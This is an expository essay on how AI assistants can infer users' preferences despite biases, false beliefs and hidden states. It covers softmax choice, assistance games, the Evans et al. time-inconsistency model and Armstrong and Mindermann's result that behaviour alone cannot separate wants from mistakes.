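# How an AI assistant can model users who choose imperfectly and whose wants, beliefs and moods it cannot see

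## What an assistant knows and does not know about its user

User modelling is the area of computing that studies how a program can represent what its user wants, what they believe, and how those wants and beliefs lead to actions. Recommendation engines, email assistants and household robots all depend on such a representation, because people seldom spell out what they want and often could not if asked. The program has to infer their wants and beliefs from their clicks, orders and refusals.

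Suppose an assistant suggests something to do each evening, and its user, who usually accepts, turns down every suggestion for a week. The seven refusals look the same to the assistant whatever their cause, but the helpful response depends on the cause. The user may have lost interest in going out, in which case the assistant should stop asking. The user may think the trams are on strike, in which case it would help to tell them that the strike ended on Monday. The user may be exhausted or low, and ready to welcome the old suggestions again in a fortnight. Or there may be a different small reason each evening.

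### What may be hidden

The most obvious unknown is the user's utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how much the user wants it. An evening at the cinema might get a 3 and an evening on the sofa a 1. Most work on assistance focuses on this unknown.

An assistant also cannot see what its user knows or believes. A user who never goes to the concert hall across the river may dislike concerts, or may not know that the hall exists. An assistant that sees only that the user never goes will tend to infer dislike, even when the user doesn't know about the hall.

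A user's choices can also depend on their mood, fatigue, attention, what they remember and how far ahead they can think. A hidden state is a condition of this sort that affects choices and that the assistant does not observe directly. *A decision-theoretic representation of assistive interfaces* (Gori, Nioche and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division, giving the assistant beliefs about the user's goals, states and capabilities. In one of its examples, an email client cannot directly observe whether its user puts urgent work before messages from friends, and has to infer this from what the user opens and answers.

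The borders between a user's wants, beliefs and moods are not sharp. A tired user may want to stay in, or may want to go out but lack the energy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* points out that preferences that conflict at two different times are not evidence of irrationality, since people change their minds. So the assistant cannot conclude from a change in behaviour alone that the user's reasoning is at fault. It mostly needs to know whether the change will last and whether better information would undo it.

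### Why the assistant cannot assume the best choice

Inferring what people want would be much easier if they always picked their best option. Economic theory long assumed such a person, who knows the alternatives, ranks every outcome and calculates which act leads to the best one. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, proposed replacing this person with one whose information and computing power match those of real organisms. The idea became known as bounded rationality, which means choosing as well as limited memory, time, information and computation allow.

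In Simon's chess example, sixteen moves in the middle of a game, eight by each player, allow about 10^24 legal continuations. Simon analyzed two such positions by examining fewer than 100 continuations in each, looking only for lines that lead to clearly won positions. Simon's house seller also decides without considering every possibility. The seller sets $15,000 as an acceptable price and treats anything above it as satisfactory, partly because offers arrive one at a time and each needs an answer before the next one comes. An observer who assumed that the seller had weighed every offer the market would ever produce might see a sale at $16,000 and conclude that the seller did not care about getting $25,000. This mistake about the seller's wants would come entirely from a wrong idea of how the seller decides.

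Simon also remarked that part of a person's "environment" may lie inside the skin. A limit on how much someone can compute is a fixed circumstance of the choice, like the weather. Two of an assistant's users with identical wants can therefore behave quite differently because one is rested and the other is tired.

Users depart from the best choice either randomly or systematically. Random slips, such as tapping the wrong button, go in no particular direction, so they average out over many evenings and the user's favourite still comes out on top. Systematic deviations push the same way every time. A user who believes that the tram takes an hour, when it takes twenty minutes, will always skip the cinema, and more data will only make the assistant more certain that the user dislikes films. In *An Optimization-Centric Theory of Mind for Human-Robot Interaction*, Dragan lists several sources of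 systematic deviation: people misunderstand how the world works, are still learning, cannot plan far enough ahead, avoid risk, or are too optimistic.

### Inference, games and hidden situations

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a utility function from observed behaviour. (Roboticists call a utility function that assigns value step by step a "reward function".) For example, a robot watches someone walk to the kitchen every morning and come back with a cup, and infers that the person wants coffee. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to criticise the method in two ways. First, the robot should not end up wanting coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes that the person behaves as an expert would when unobserved, but someone who wants help will explain things, show where the spare beans are and make coffee less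 efficiently than they could. Another problem is that many utility functions fit the same behaviour, which becomes much worse when the user's mistakes are unknown too.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed the assistance game, in which a human and a robot act in a shared world and receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on a parameter, theta, which represents what the human wants. Only the human sees theta, but both players know the prior, which is the probability of each value of theta before anyone acts. Because they share a payoff, the robot gains by learning theta and the human gains by revealing it.

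In their office-supplies example, the human values a paperclip at theta and a staple at 1 − theta. The human first makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose theta is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. If the human ignores the robot, they make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that began with every theta equally likely can then infer only that theta is above one half. It estimates the average at 0.75 and makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to this human. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, and the robot interprets this as near-indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each looks like a mistake because the human loses 0.04, but it can be a deliberate signal that gains them 3.2 from the robot's choice.

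A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a model of acting over time when the actor must infer a hidden part of the situation. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot helping a human in a kitchen. The human wants either a sandwich or tomato soup, and the robot updates its probabilities about which each time the human prepares a slice of bread or tomato. As long as the human ignores the robot, the human is part of the robot's surroundings and the robot faces an ordinary POMDP. Once the human starts to choose actions partly for what the robot will infer from them, the two are playing an assistance game.

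Hadfield-Menell and colleagues connected the two models by proving that any assistance game reduces to a POMDP. The robot needs to keep track of only the current state of the world and its probabilities over theta. The reduced problem is large, though, because it needs a separate plan for the human under every possible theta. In the kitchen, with four possible moves for each player, two recipes give 4² × 4 = 64 joint actions at each step, and ten recipes give over four million. Malik and colleagues found a way to compute the human's response directly, which reduces the number to the robot's own four moves. Their method also works with an imperfect human, as long as the human's choices depend in a known way on the value of each action.

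The basic game still leaves out much of what is needed to model a tired or misinformed user. Theta is the only thing the human knows that the robot does not, and it never changes. The modeller has to add anything else that affects the user's choices, such as a false belief about trams or a bad week.

### Softmax choice

The usual way to allow for mistakes is noisy rationality, or softmax choice. The user picks option a with probability

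P(a) = exp(beta × U(a)) / sum over all options b of exp(beta × U(b)).

Here U(a) is the value of the option and beta sets how sharply choices follow value. Suppose going out is worth 3, staying in is worth 1, and beta is 1. Then exp(3) is about 20.1 and exp(1) about 2.7, so the user goes out with probability 20.1 / 22.8, or 88 percent. That probability is 50 percent at beta = 0 and 99.8 percent at beta = 3. If going out were worth only 1.2, the user would choose it 55 percent of the time at beta = 1. The model is attractive because it has people often choose the worse option when the difference in value is small, but rarely when it is large.

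The assistant then uses the formula to update its beliefs about the user. It multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis about the user by the probability that such a user would have made the observed choice, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. Dragan suggests inferring beta along with the user's wants. If the assistant then infers that the user is wildly irrational, that is a warning that the model itself may be wrong.

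A large beta does not guarantee that the assistant learns much. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a case where a human and a robot take turns placing blocks, and the human has one of two shapes in mind. For the first shape, the next block must go at the side. For the second, it can go at the side or on top, since both places need a block eventually. A perfect builder who wants the first shape always goes to the side, and one who wants the second does so half the time, so a block at the side can at most double the odds on the first shape. If the robot started at 30 percent for that shape, it ends at 46 percent and builds the other one, even though the human made the only correct move. The robot learns so little because it assumes that the human acts alone. In the games the paper studies, a robot that expects the human to choose moves for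 what they reveal can identify the goal in a single step.

### Noise as a hidden state

Softmax looks like a theory of error. It has another reading, in which nobody errs at all.

Economists reached the same formula while studying choices such as whether to travel by car, bus or train. *Probabilistic Choice Models* (Heckman, 2023) presents it as the conditional logit model. Suppose the user's real value for each option a is U(a) + e(a). The assistant knows U(a), but only the user sees the shock e(a), which might come from a headache, a friend's message or a sudden wish for noodles. The user always takes the option with the highest total. Suppose also that the shocks are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, for which the chance of a draw below x is exp(−exp(−x)).

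How often does this perfect maximiser choose a? Fix the shock on a at some value x. Option b loses to a if its own shock falls below x + U(a) − U(b), which happens with probability

exp(−exp(−x) × exp(U(b) − U(a))).

The shocks are independent, so the chance that every rival loses is the product of these terms. Multiply that by the Gumbel density at x, which is exp(−x) × exp(−exp(−x)), and the result is

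exp(−x) × exp(−exp(−x) × S), where S is the sum of exp(U(b) − U(a)) over all options, a included.

The last step is to integrate over all values of x. Substituting t = exp(−x) turns the integral into that of exp(−tS) for t from zero to infinity, which equals 1/S. This is exp(U(a)) divided by the sum of exp(U(b)) over all b, which is the softmax formula with beta = 1. Dividing every shock by beta gives the general formula.

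According to Train (2003), in *Logit*, Duncan Luce derived the logit formula in 1959 from an assumption about choice probabilities alone, Anthony Marley later showed that it follows if the unseen part of utility has a Gumbel distribution, and Daniel McFadden proved the converse in 1974.

Beta can measure how careless the user is, but it can equally measure how much of what influences the user is hidden from the assistant. Both explanations produce the same choice frequencies, but they call for different responses from the assistant. A gentle "are you sure?" helps a user who slipped but annoys one who chose differently because of an unseen headache.

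The equivalence holds only if the shocks are independent across options, as Bierlaire specifies in *Derivation of the logit model*. If going out and staying in are equally good, each has probability one half. But if "out by tram" and "out by bus" are listed as separate options, each as good as staying in, softmax gives going out a probability of two thirds. This is because the formula treats the shocks to tram and bus as independent, whereas a real bad mood would count against both. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this problem by merging equivalent block placements before they apply the formula.

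The shocks must also be independent over time, with the hidden state drawn afresh at every choice. *Dynamic Random Utility* (Frick, Iijima and Strzalecki, 2019) describes what happens when they are not. Someone who voted Republican in 2016 is more likely to vote Republican in 2020 than someone who voted Democrat in 2016, because the first vote reveals a taste that persists. The later choice seems to an outsider to depend on the earlier one, but the voter is only maximising a utility that changes slowly.

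The assistant with the seven refusals goes wrong here. Suppose it starts 99 percent sure that its user likes going out (3 against 1, beta = 1) and gives a 1 percent chance to a user who likes staying in by the same margin. Under softmax with fresh noise each evening, every refusal multiplies the odds that the user is a homebody by 7.4. After three refusals the assistant is 80 percent sure that it has a homebody, and after seven the odds exceed 12,000 to 1. Inferring beta as well would not correct the error, because a low beta describes an erratic user and this one has been regular, out nearly every night and then in for a week. If the assistant also allows a 5 percent chance of a bad week, in which either sort of user stays in nine evenings out of ten, it is still 85 percent sure after seven refusals that its user likes going out.

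## Inferring what a tempted or misinformed diner wants

The assistant could recognise a bad week from a run of refusals, which fresh noise rarely produces. Temptation and false beliefs also leave patterns, and Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a user model to detect them. They had in mind cases like a person who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A softmax model can predict this person's next cigarette very well and still be wrong about what the person values.

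In their example, someone walks through a small town to find lunch. The town is a grid with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two identical doughnut shops, D1 and D2. D1 is slightly closer to the start. D2 is on the shortest route to the cafe, but a longer route to the cafe avoids D2 and passes the noodle shop.

Alice walks the shortest route towards the cafe and turns into D2 just before she gets there. This is odd whatever she wants. If she wanted a doughnut, D1 was closer, and if she wanted the cafe, she should have kept walking. Beth eats at the cafe but takes the long way round to get there, which seems wasteful.

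### How a plan comes apart on the way

Evans and colleagues explain both walks with hyperbolic discounting, in which a person multiplies the value of anything d steps away by 1/(1 + kd). The constant k measures how impatient the person is.

If k = 1 and delay is measured in days, a hundred dollars now is worth 100 and 110 dollars tomorrow is worth 110/2 = 55, so the person takes the hundred. If both payments are thirty days further away, they are worth 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger one. When day 30 arrives, the person takes the hundred after all. This discounting is unrealistically steep for money, but smaller values of k give the same kind of reversal with other sums. Exponential discounting, which multiplies value by the same factor for every day of delay, never produces a reversal, because the larger payment always comes one day after the smaller.

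The model gives each restaurant two payoffs, one on arrival and one a step later, so a doughnut can be lovely at first and regrettable afterwards. Suppose a doughnut is worth 10 on arrival and −6 a step later, while the cafe is worth nothing on arrival and 12 a step later. Suppose also that D1 is four steps from the start, D2 is five, and the cafe is seven by the short route and nine by the long one. With k = 1, lunch looks like this:

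| Option | Value seen from the start | Value seen from one step outside D2 |
|---|---|---|
| Doughnut at D1 | 1.00 | |
| Doughnut at D2 | 0.81 | 3.00 |
| Cafe by the short route | 1.33 | 2.40 |
| Cafe by the long route | 1.09 | |

Alice sets out for the cafe because its value, 1.33, is the highest in the first column. Outside D2, she now values the doughnut more than the cafe, so she goes in. She is naive in the economists' sense, because she plans as though she will keep valuing the doughnut as she does when it is still far away.

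Beth has the same wants and the same k, but she is sophisticated, meaning she correctly predicts her own later choices. She knows that the short route would end at D2, so that route is worth 0.81 to her. The long route is worth 1.09 and D1 is worth 1.00, so she takes the long route. If someone closed the long route, she would go straight to D1. If the cafe gave a reward of 16 instead of 12, she would take the short route and correctly expect to walk past D2, since 16/5 = 3.2 is more than 3.

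In the mathematics the two planners differ by one symbol. The expected utility of taking action a in place s, at a delay of d steps, is

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a)/(1 + kd) + the average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1),

where s′ is the next place and a′ the next action. To plan, a person has to predict a′. The naive planner predicts it by softmax over values computed at delay d + 1, which is how the options look from here. The sophisticated planner uses values computed at delay 0, which is how the options will look on arrival. Both actually choose at delay 0, so only the sophisticated planner's prediction comes true.

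In the model, people can also be wrong about the town. Each walker has probabilities for which shops are open, plans with them, and updates them by Bayes' rule on seeing a shop. A walker who is sure that a closed noodle shop is open will set off for it. False beliefs can also come from forgetting, which *More than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) treats as a limit that an assistant can estimate.

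### From the walk back to the wants

Five things describe a walker: beliefs about the town, utilities, type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated), the discount rate k, and the softmax parameter beta. To infer them, the observer weights the prior probability of each possible walker by how likely that walker was to take the observed walk.

Evans and colleagues gave each of the five unknowns an independent, uniform prior over a bounded range. They limited the continuous ones to a grid of values and computed the posterior by going through the combinations.

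If Alice knows which shops are open, the posterior leaves two explanations for her walk: her choices are very noisy, or she is naive. If she is naive, then with the numbers above, she would have gone to D1 at the outset if the cafe's payoff were below 9, and walked past D2 if it were above 15. The cafe is therefore worth between 9 and 15 to her, compared with a total of 4 for the doughnut, so under the model she prefers the cafe even though she ate a doughnut.

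The same can happen over several lunches. In one set of three episodes, the person ends up at a doughnut shop twice and at the cafe once, and the cafe visit is Beth's detour. The model that allows for time inconsistency assigns a posterior probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the cafe. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for doughnuts. It has to treat the detour as noise, and the high noise level it infers makes its predictions about the next lunch vague. I would not rely heavily on the 0.59 by itself, since it is only about three to two in favour of the cafe, though it rises if the observer initially assumes that very noisy walkers are rare.

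Procrastination works the same way. In slides on the paper, Evans and colleagues describe someone who promises to comment on a friend's draft and then puts it off for the whole week before the deadline. Doing the work takes away 1 unit of utility, once, and adds R units for every remaining day. A person who does not discount will do the work if six days of benefit exceed the loss, which means R must be above about one sixth. A naive discounter with k = 1 feels half a unit less of the loss by waiting until tomorrow and gives up only R/2 in benefit, so this person puts the work off every day for any R below 1. An observer who assumes good planning concludes that the promiser hardly cares about the friend, and must also assume a lot of noise to explain the promise. An observer who allows for discounting infers a higher value for helping, though still a low one.

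### Do people read the walks the same way?

Evans and colleagues tested the model against human judges in three experiments. In the first, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew the walker had accurate information and had already seen the walker go efficiently to the cafe at two earlier lunches. They then scored four explanations from 1 to 3. The highest-scoring explanation was giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding temptation for Beth, ahead of explanations such as a wish for variety or a long walk. This shows that people readily explain odd routes by temptation, but not that they can infer the preference, because the earlier lunches had already revealed it.

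The second experiment removed those hints, so the judges saw no earlier lunches and were not told that the walker was well informed. In Beth's case, the noodle shop was now closed. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk in their own words, and forty explained Beth's. One judge thought that the walker had been heading for noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the cafe. On this reading, the detour had nothing to do with doughnuts.

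The model also infers this explanation. If the walker strongly believes that the noodle shop is open, the detour is best explained by a high utility for noodles, but if the walker knows that it is closed, the detour gives no information about that utility. Both the model and the judges ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation. Temptation explains the walk only if the utilities fall in a narrow range, such as 9 to 15 for Alice, whereas not knowing about D1 would explain the same walk for almost anyone who likes doughnuts. The model and the judges agreed on which three of the four kinds of explanation were best, but this is a fairly weak test because they only had to agree on the worst one.

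Observing a second lunch might help distinguish the two explanations for Beth's detour. If she finds the noodle shop closed on Monday and makes the same detour on Tuesday, ignorance is no longer a good explanation. But observing more lunches does not always help. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that the behaviour of people who discount non-exponentially generally leaves their wants too uncertain to identify the right policy.

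In the third experiment, fifty people saw the three lunches with two doughnut visits, and 27 of them (54 percent) thought that the walker preferred the cafe. Evans and colleagues compare this with the model's 59 percent, but the match is weaker than it looks. With one answer per person, the margin of error is about 14 points (the paper gives 7, which is roughly one standard error), so the judges may have been evenly split. The percentages also measure different things, since one is the share of judges who chose the cafe and the other is the model's confidence in that answer. If every judge had been 59 percent sure of the cafe and had given a best guess, all fifty would have answered "cafe". The result does count against the rule that people want most what they choose most often, because judges who followed it would nearly all have answered "doughnuts".

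### Why agreement with judges is not enough

Even a perfect match would have shown only that the model reasons like its human judges, because the walkers were drawings on a grid, with no true wants to check against. Evans and colleagues themselves called for a better standard than human judgement.

There is some reason to trust the judges. In *Asymmetric Naïveté*, Fedyk (2025) had people do a tedious task online and estimated their present-bias factor at 0.82. This factor is the extra weight people put on anything that is not immediate, and a value of 1 means no present bias. The participants put other people's factor at 0.87 and their own at 1.03. People seem to be decent judges of other people's temptations but not of their own, so an assistant could not fix the problem just by asking Alice whether she expects to give in.

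People judging what someone else values also tend to be swayed by their own moral views, which matters when one option is a vegetarian cafe and the other sells doughnuts. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, discuss a story about Jim, who believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination and acts on it. Readers tend to deny that Jim values discrimination. When Jim instead believes in discrimination and feels a pull towards equality, they tend to say that he does value equality. In both versions Jim acts against his considered view and wishes that he wouldn't. Readers are also less inclined to see weakness of will when they approve of the desire that the person acts on. Newman and colleagues attribute this to a belief that everyone has a good "true self". A replication described in *Reply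 to decision letter #372* found that people attribute morally good changes to the true self more than bad ones, with mean ratings of 68.4 and 54.9.

A judge who thinks of salad as virtuous may therefore see temptation in Alice's walk partly because she ended up with a doughnut. Evans and colleagues could have tested this by swapping the signs, so that the walker heads for doughnuts but turns into the vegetarian cafe at the last moment. If judges then stopped mentioning temptation, their views on food would explain part of their agreement with the model.

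The model's account of impatience is also open to doubt. In *Complexity and Time*, Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024) asked people to value sums paid at once, such as 50 dollars shrunk twelve times by 4 percent, which is about 30.60 dollars. People undervalued sums that shrank a few times and overvalued sums that shrank many times, much as they do with real delays. A standard discounting model fitted to these answers gave a present-bias factor of 0.85, which can only reflect bad arithmetic because nobody had to wait. An assistant that estimates k from a user's choices between dated payments may be measuring the same errors. Inferring impatience is safer in Alice's case, because she changes her mind about the same two lunches as they get closer. Enke and colleagues found that comparisons of this sort, in which both payments move by the same delay, do not have this problem.

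Finally, someone has to decide which of Alice's conflicting wants count as her preferences. The model treats her undiscounted utilities as her preferences and her discounting as a bias. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* objects when economists do this, because it assumes a rational person trapped inside a psychological shell. When Alice is outside D2, she does want the doughnut. I think the objection is weaker when the user has asked for help in advance, as the smoker who wishes to quit might, but a record of lunches doesn't contain that request.

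### Driving round the doughnuts

In *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022) put the tempted diner in a self-driving car. (They use "centaur" to mean a human and an AI that act together as one decision-maker.) The diner likes vegan food best, then doughnuts, then noodles, and has asked the car to go to the vegan restaurant. At each step the AI proposes a move, and the diner either allows it or makes a small effort to override it. The AI knows the destination but not how steeply the diner discounts future rewards or how much the diner minds taking over.

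The simulated diner assumes that the AI will behave as the diner wishes from the next step on. The diner therefore overrides a move only if it loses more, by the diner's present valuation, than the effort of overriding. With the payoffs used earlier, if Alice is outside D2 and the car drives on to the cafe, she loses 3 − 2.4 = 0.6, so she takes the wheel if the effort of doing so is less than 0.6. If the car instead turns off onto the long route two steps after the start, when the cafe is five steps away by the short route and seven by the long one, she loses only 12/7 − 12/9 = 0.38. So if the effort of overriding is between 0.38 and 0.6, Alice will let the car take the long route around the doughnuts but won't let it drive her past them.

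The AI began with 2,000 hypotheses about the diner, combining 400 discount rates with five override costs, and discarded those that did not fit what the diner did. When the discount rate was 0.5 or lower, the diner agreed with the AI and they drove straight to the restaurant. When it was 2 or higher, the outcome depended on the override cost. If that cost was 0.2 or below, the diner stopped for doughnuts every time and the AI learned to go along with it. If it was 0.4 or above, the diner put up with the direct route. Between those values, the AI tried the direct route in the first episodes, was overridden, and took the detour from then on, which added two steps and greatly improved the diner's result.

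The diners were all simulated, using the same family of models that the AI was searching. The experiment therefore shows that the method works when the user model is right, but not how real passengers would react to an unexplained detour. The AI was also told the destination. An assistant with only the three lunches as evidence would have put the probability that its user preferred the cafe at 0.59. If it steered the user to the cafe, it would by its own estimate have a 41 percent chance of steering them away from the lunch they wanted.

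Another approach is to change the town instead. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) studies how to get a tempted person to a goal by removing distracting tasks or adding shortcuts. Çelikok and colleagues rule out removal because it takes options away from the user, and in their set-up the diner can override every move. But the detour works only because overriding is a nuisance, so the diner's freedom depends a good deal on how easy it is to take over from the car.

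Çelikok and colleagues also tested a misinformed user. In this task a person gathers food and keeps a shelter standing, and every move fails 10 percent of the time. The simulated human believed that diagonal moves always fail and that other moves fail 55 percent of the time. The AI knew the true rate and worked out the human's beliefs within about ten of the hundred steps. It then did better than both the human alone and an AI that ignored the human and kept provoking overrides, because in some places the human would let a diagonal move pass. When the researchers swapped the beliefs, making the AI the pessimist, it learned to do roughly what the human would have done. The AI follows the same procedure in both cases and cannot tell from it which of the two is misinformed.

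Sometimes a user's false belief stops an AI from helping at all. Çelikok and colleagues imagine a rover collecting rock samples, with an AI that rightly trusts the rover's long-range sensor and a human who thinks the sensor is nearly useless. The AI plans to measure every rock from the starting corner and fetch only the good ones. The human would override this plan, because readings from far away barely change their mind. The AI could repeat the measurements until the human was convinced, but that can take longer than driving to every rock.

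## Why behaviour alone cannot separate wants from mistakes

Evans and colleagues could infer that Alice prefers the cafe because they had decided in advance which mistakes a walker can make. Their walkers could be impatient, misinformed or careless, but could not, for example, head for whatever they liked least. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that without any such restriction, an assistant can learn nothing about what a person wants, however long it watches them.

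### Any wants fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a utility function R and a planner p. R gives each action in each situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner, which includes all of the person's biases, false beliefs and lapses, turns R into a policy, p(R), which specifies what the person does in every situation. They assume the assistant already knows the whole policy, so observing the person further could not help. The assistant's only task is to find a planner and a utility function for which p(R) equals that policy.

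Every utility function R fits the observed behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores R and always outputs the observed policy. The fit is equally good whether R matches the person's real wants or rates every meal as terrible.

Suppose a user goes out every evening and could have stayed in. At least three pairs explain this perfectly:

| Planner | Value of going out | Value of staying in | What would help this user |
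|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate value | 1 | 0 | Suggesting outings |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate value | −1 | 0 | Keeping the user at home |
| Indifferent: goes out whatever the values are | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

The greedy explanation looks sensible here only because the example is small. Over a whole life, it gives a value of 1 to everything the person does, including wrong turns and cigarettes they wish they hadn't smoked. If it were right, nobody would ever make a mistake, and an assistant could never improve on what its user already does.

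A reversed utility function can also be paired with a sensible planner, unlike the anti-greedy planner, which sounds absurd. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, a poker player holds a full house that only four tens can beat, and the opponent is betting confidently. The player calls. A player who wants the money would call after working out that four tens are very unlikely. A player who is in love with the opponent and hopes to lose would also call, after reading the opponent's confidence as a sign that the opponent has the better hand. The two utility functions are exact opposites in this hand. Watching the player in other games might help, but only if the assistant assumes something about how the player forms beliefs in those games.

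Inverse reinforcement learning also has milder ambiguities. Doubling every value, or adding 5 to all of them, does not change what is best for the user. Other ambiguities disappear once the assistant has watched a perfect planner in enough different environments. Neither fact helps separate wants from mistakes when the planner is unknown, because the planner can differ in every environment.

### What a wrong guess can cost

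Armstrong and Mindermann show that the assistant cannot find a cautious plan that does reasonably well whatever the user wants. They use a bound on regret from Tom Everitt and colleagues. Regret is the value of the best plan minus the value of the plan the assistant followed.

Under any utility function R, the regret of the assistant's plan is B − V, where V is the plan's value and B is the value of the best plan. If the user's utility function is really −R, every value changes sign and the worst plan, worth W under R, becomes the best, so the regret is V − W. The two regrets add up to B − W, the regret of the worst plan under R, so at least one of them must be half of that or more. Since the assistant can't rule out either R or −R, its regret could always be at least half the maximum. For example, if it is planning one evening and the two options are worth 1 and −1, the maximum regret is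 2. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected regret of 1 under both R and −R, and no other rule has a lower worst-case expected regret.

This is a worst case over every conceivable utility function, so it does not predict how a real assistant would do. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give a more ordinary example, a simulated system that recommends one of 1,000 videos each day. Five numbers describe what a user enjoys, and five more describe which tricks, such as cliffhangers, work on that user. The user watches a video to the end with probability

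exp(−D² − E²),

where D is the distance between the video and the user's tastes, and E is the same distance for the tricks. D and E play identical parts in the formula, so viewing records cannot show which five numbers are the tastes. The difference matters a great deal to the user, who gains 10 − 100D² from watching, compared with doing something else. A system that knew all ten numbers and tried to get videos finished succeeded about 77 percent of the time and left users worse off, at about −2.4. One that chose by taste alone got only 46 percent of its videos finished, but its users came out at about +3. The exact figures depend on the formula that Gorman and Armstrong chose.

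### Preferring the simpler explanation

Scientists face a similar problem when many theories fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. The standard formal measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the thing being measured. A simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for every extra bit of program length. One might expect this prior to make the anti-greedy planner and similar planners improbable.

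Armstrong and Mindermann argue that favouring simpler explanations doesn't separate wants from mistakes. The shortest program that produces a planner and utility function fitting the behaviour needs only a short addition to run the planner on the utility function, which gives the policy. A few more lines turn the policy into an indifferent planner ("ignore the input and do this") or into a utility function that assigns 1 to doing what the policy does. So all three explanations in the table are nearly as short as the shortest possible one. Any pair (p, R) of planner and utility function also has a counterpart of similar length, in which R has its signs reversed and the planner reverses them back before using it.

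These results depend on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the program "0" produces the user's true planner and utility function, while any other planner and utility function take a million symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore require a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as flipping the signs add at most a small constant c to the program's length. They don't say how small c must be, and computer scientists have no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so they call the simplicity results semi-formal. The result that any R fits the behaviour is an ordinary theorem.

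A small difference in program length can also matter more than the phrase "comparable complexity" suggests. If reversing the signs adds five bits, a simplicity prior favours the original over its mirror image by 32 to 1. But watching the user would never improve those odds, so the assistant would still assign a 3 percent chance to the user wanting the exact opposite. The odds could favour the mirror image in a language where finding the smallest number takes less code than finding the largest.

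Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true pair is much longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to record how strong each bias is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why this effect, called anchoring, seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is less convincing. Human behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest way to describe it might be to describe what people want and how they go about getting it. The true pair would then be the shortest, and the degenerate ones would be slightly longer because they are built from it. Armstrong and Mindermann reply in part that people have looked for a simple way to separate wants from biases for thousands of years without finding one, though they accept that this is not a proof.

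Penalising slow programs as well as long ones makes little difference, since the indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the policy itself.

### Where the missing information could come from

The assistant needs an assumption about the planner or the utility function that it cannot get from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption. Gorman and Armstrong explain the need for it in terms of information. Suppose a user is equally likely to prefer going out or staying in and, independently, equally likely to pick the option they prefer or the other one. Describing this user takes two yes-or-no answers, one about what they prefer and one about whether they pick it, but watching them reveals only whether they went out, which is one answer. Assuming that people mostly pick what they prefer would provide the second.

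People make such assumptions about each other all the time. The blog post *Normative assumptions* points out that almost everyone agrees that anchoring is a bias rather than something people value. An assistant could start from a few agreed examples like this. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes two possible outcomes. In the optimistic one, a few labelled examples teach the assistant the general idea of a bias, and it can then learn the rest from psychology papers and novels. In the pessimistic one, biases and preferences are too tangled for a few examples to separate. Being willing to pay more for chocolate after seeing a large number is formally similar to wanting it more when hungry, yet people call the first a bias and the second a preference.

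Reading more does not by itself get round the theorem, because writing is behaviour too. Without some initial idea of what a preference is, an assistant could treat a paper on anchoring as just another thing people do. Today's chat models can explain why anchoring is a bias, which is some evidence for the optimistic view. But they learned this from text full of human judgements, so they still rely on people's normative assumptions. Those judgements also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument.

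Another candidate is expressed regret. Suppose a user stays in and then says, "I wish I had gone." Perhaps the user wanted to go but gave in to tiredness, or wanted to stay in and said this to be polite. If both explanations predict the choice and the remark equally well, Bayes' rule leaves their odds unchanged. A normative assumption would then adjust those odds, and might multiply the odds on the first explanation by four. According to the post on regret, changing the prior would have the same effect, and such assumptions are part of the definition of what the user wants. But people also regret sensible decisions that turn out badly, such as leaving the umbrella at home when the forecast gave a 5 percent chance of rain, so the assistant would have to discount regret that depends on what the user found out later.

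Sammy Martin, commenting on Armstrong's post, suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If a user orders doughnuts but approves when the assistant orders salad, the assistant has two kinds of evidence about the same wants. This method also assumes that the user's wants stay the same between acting and approving, while the biases change.

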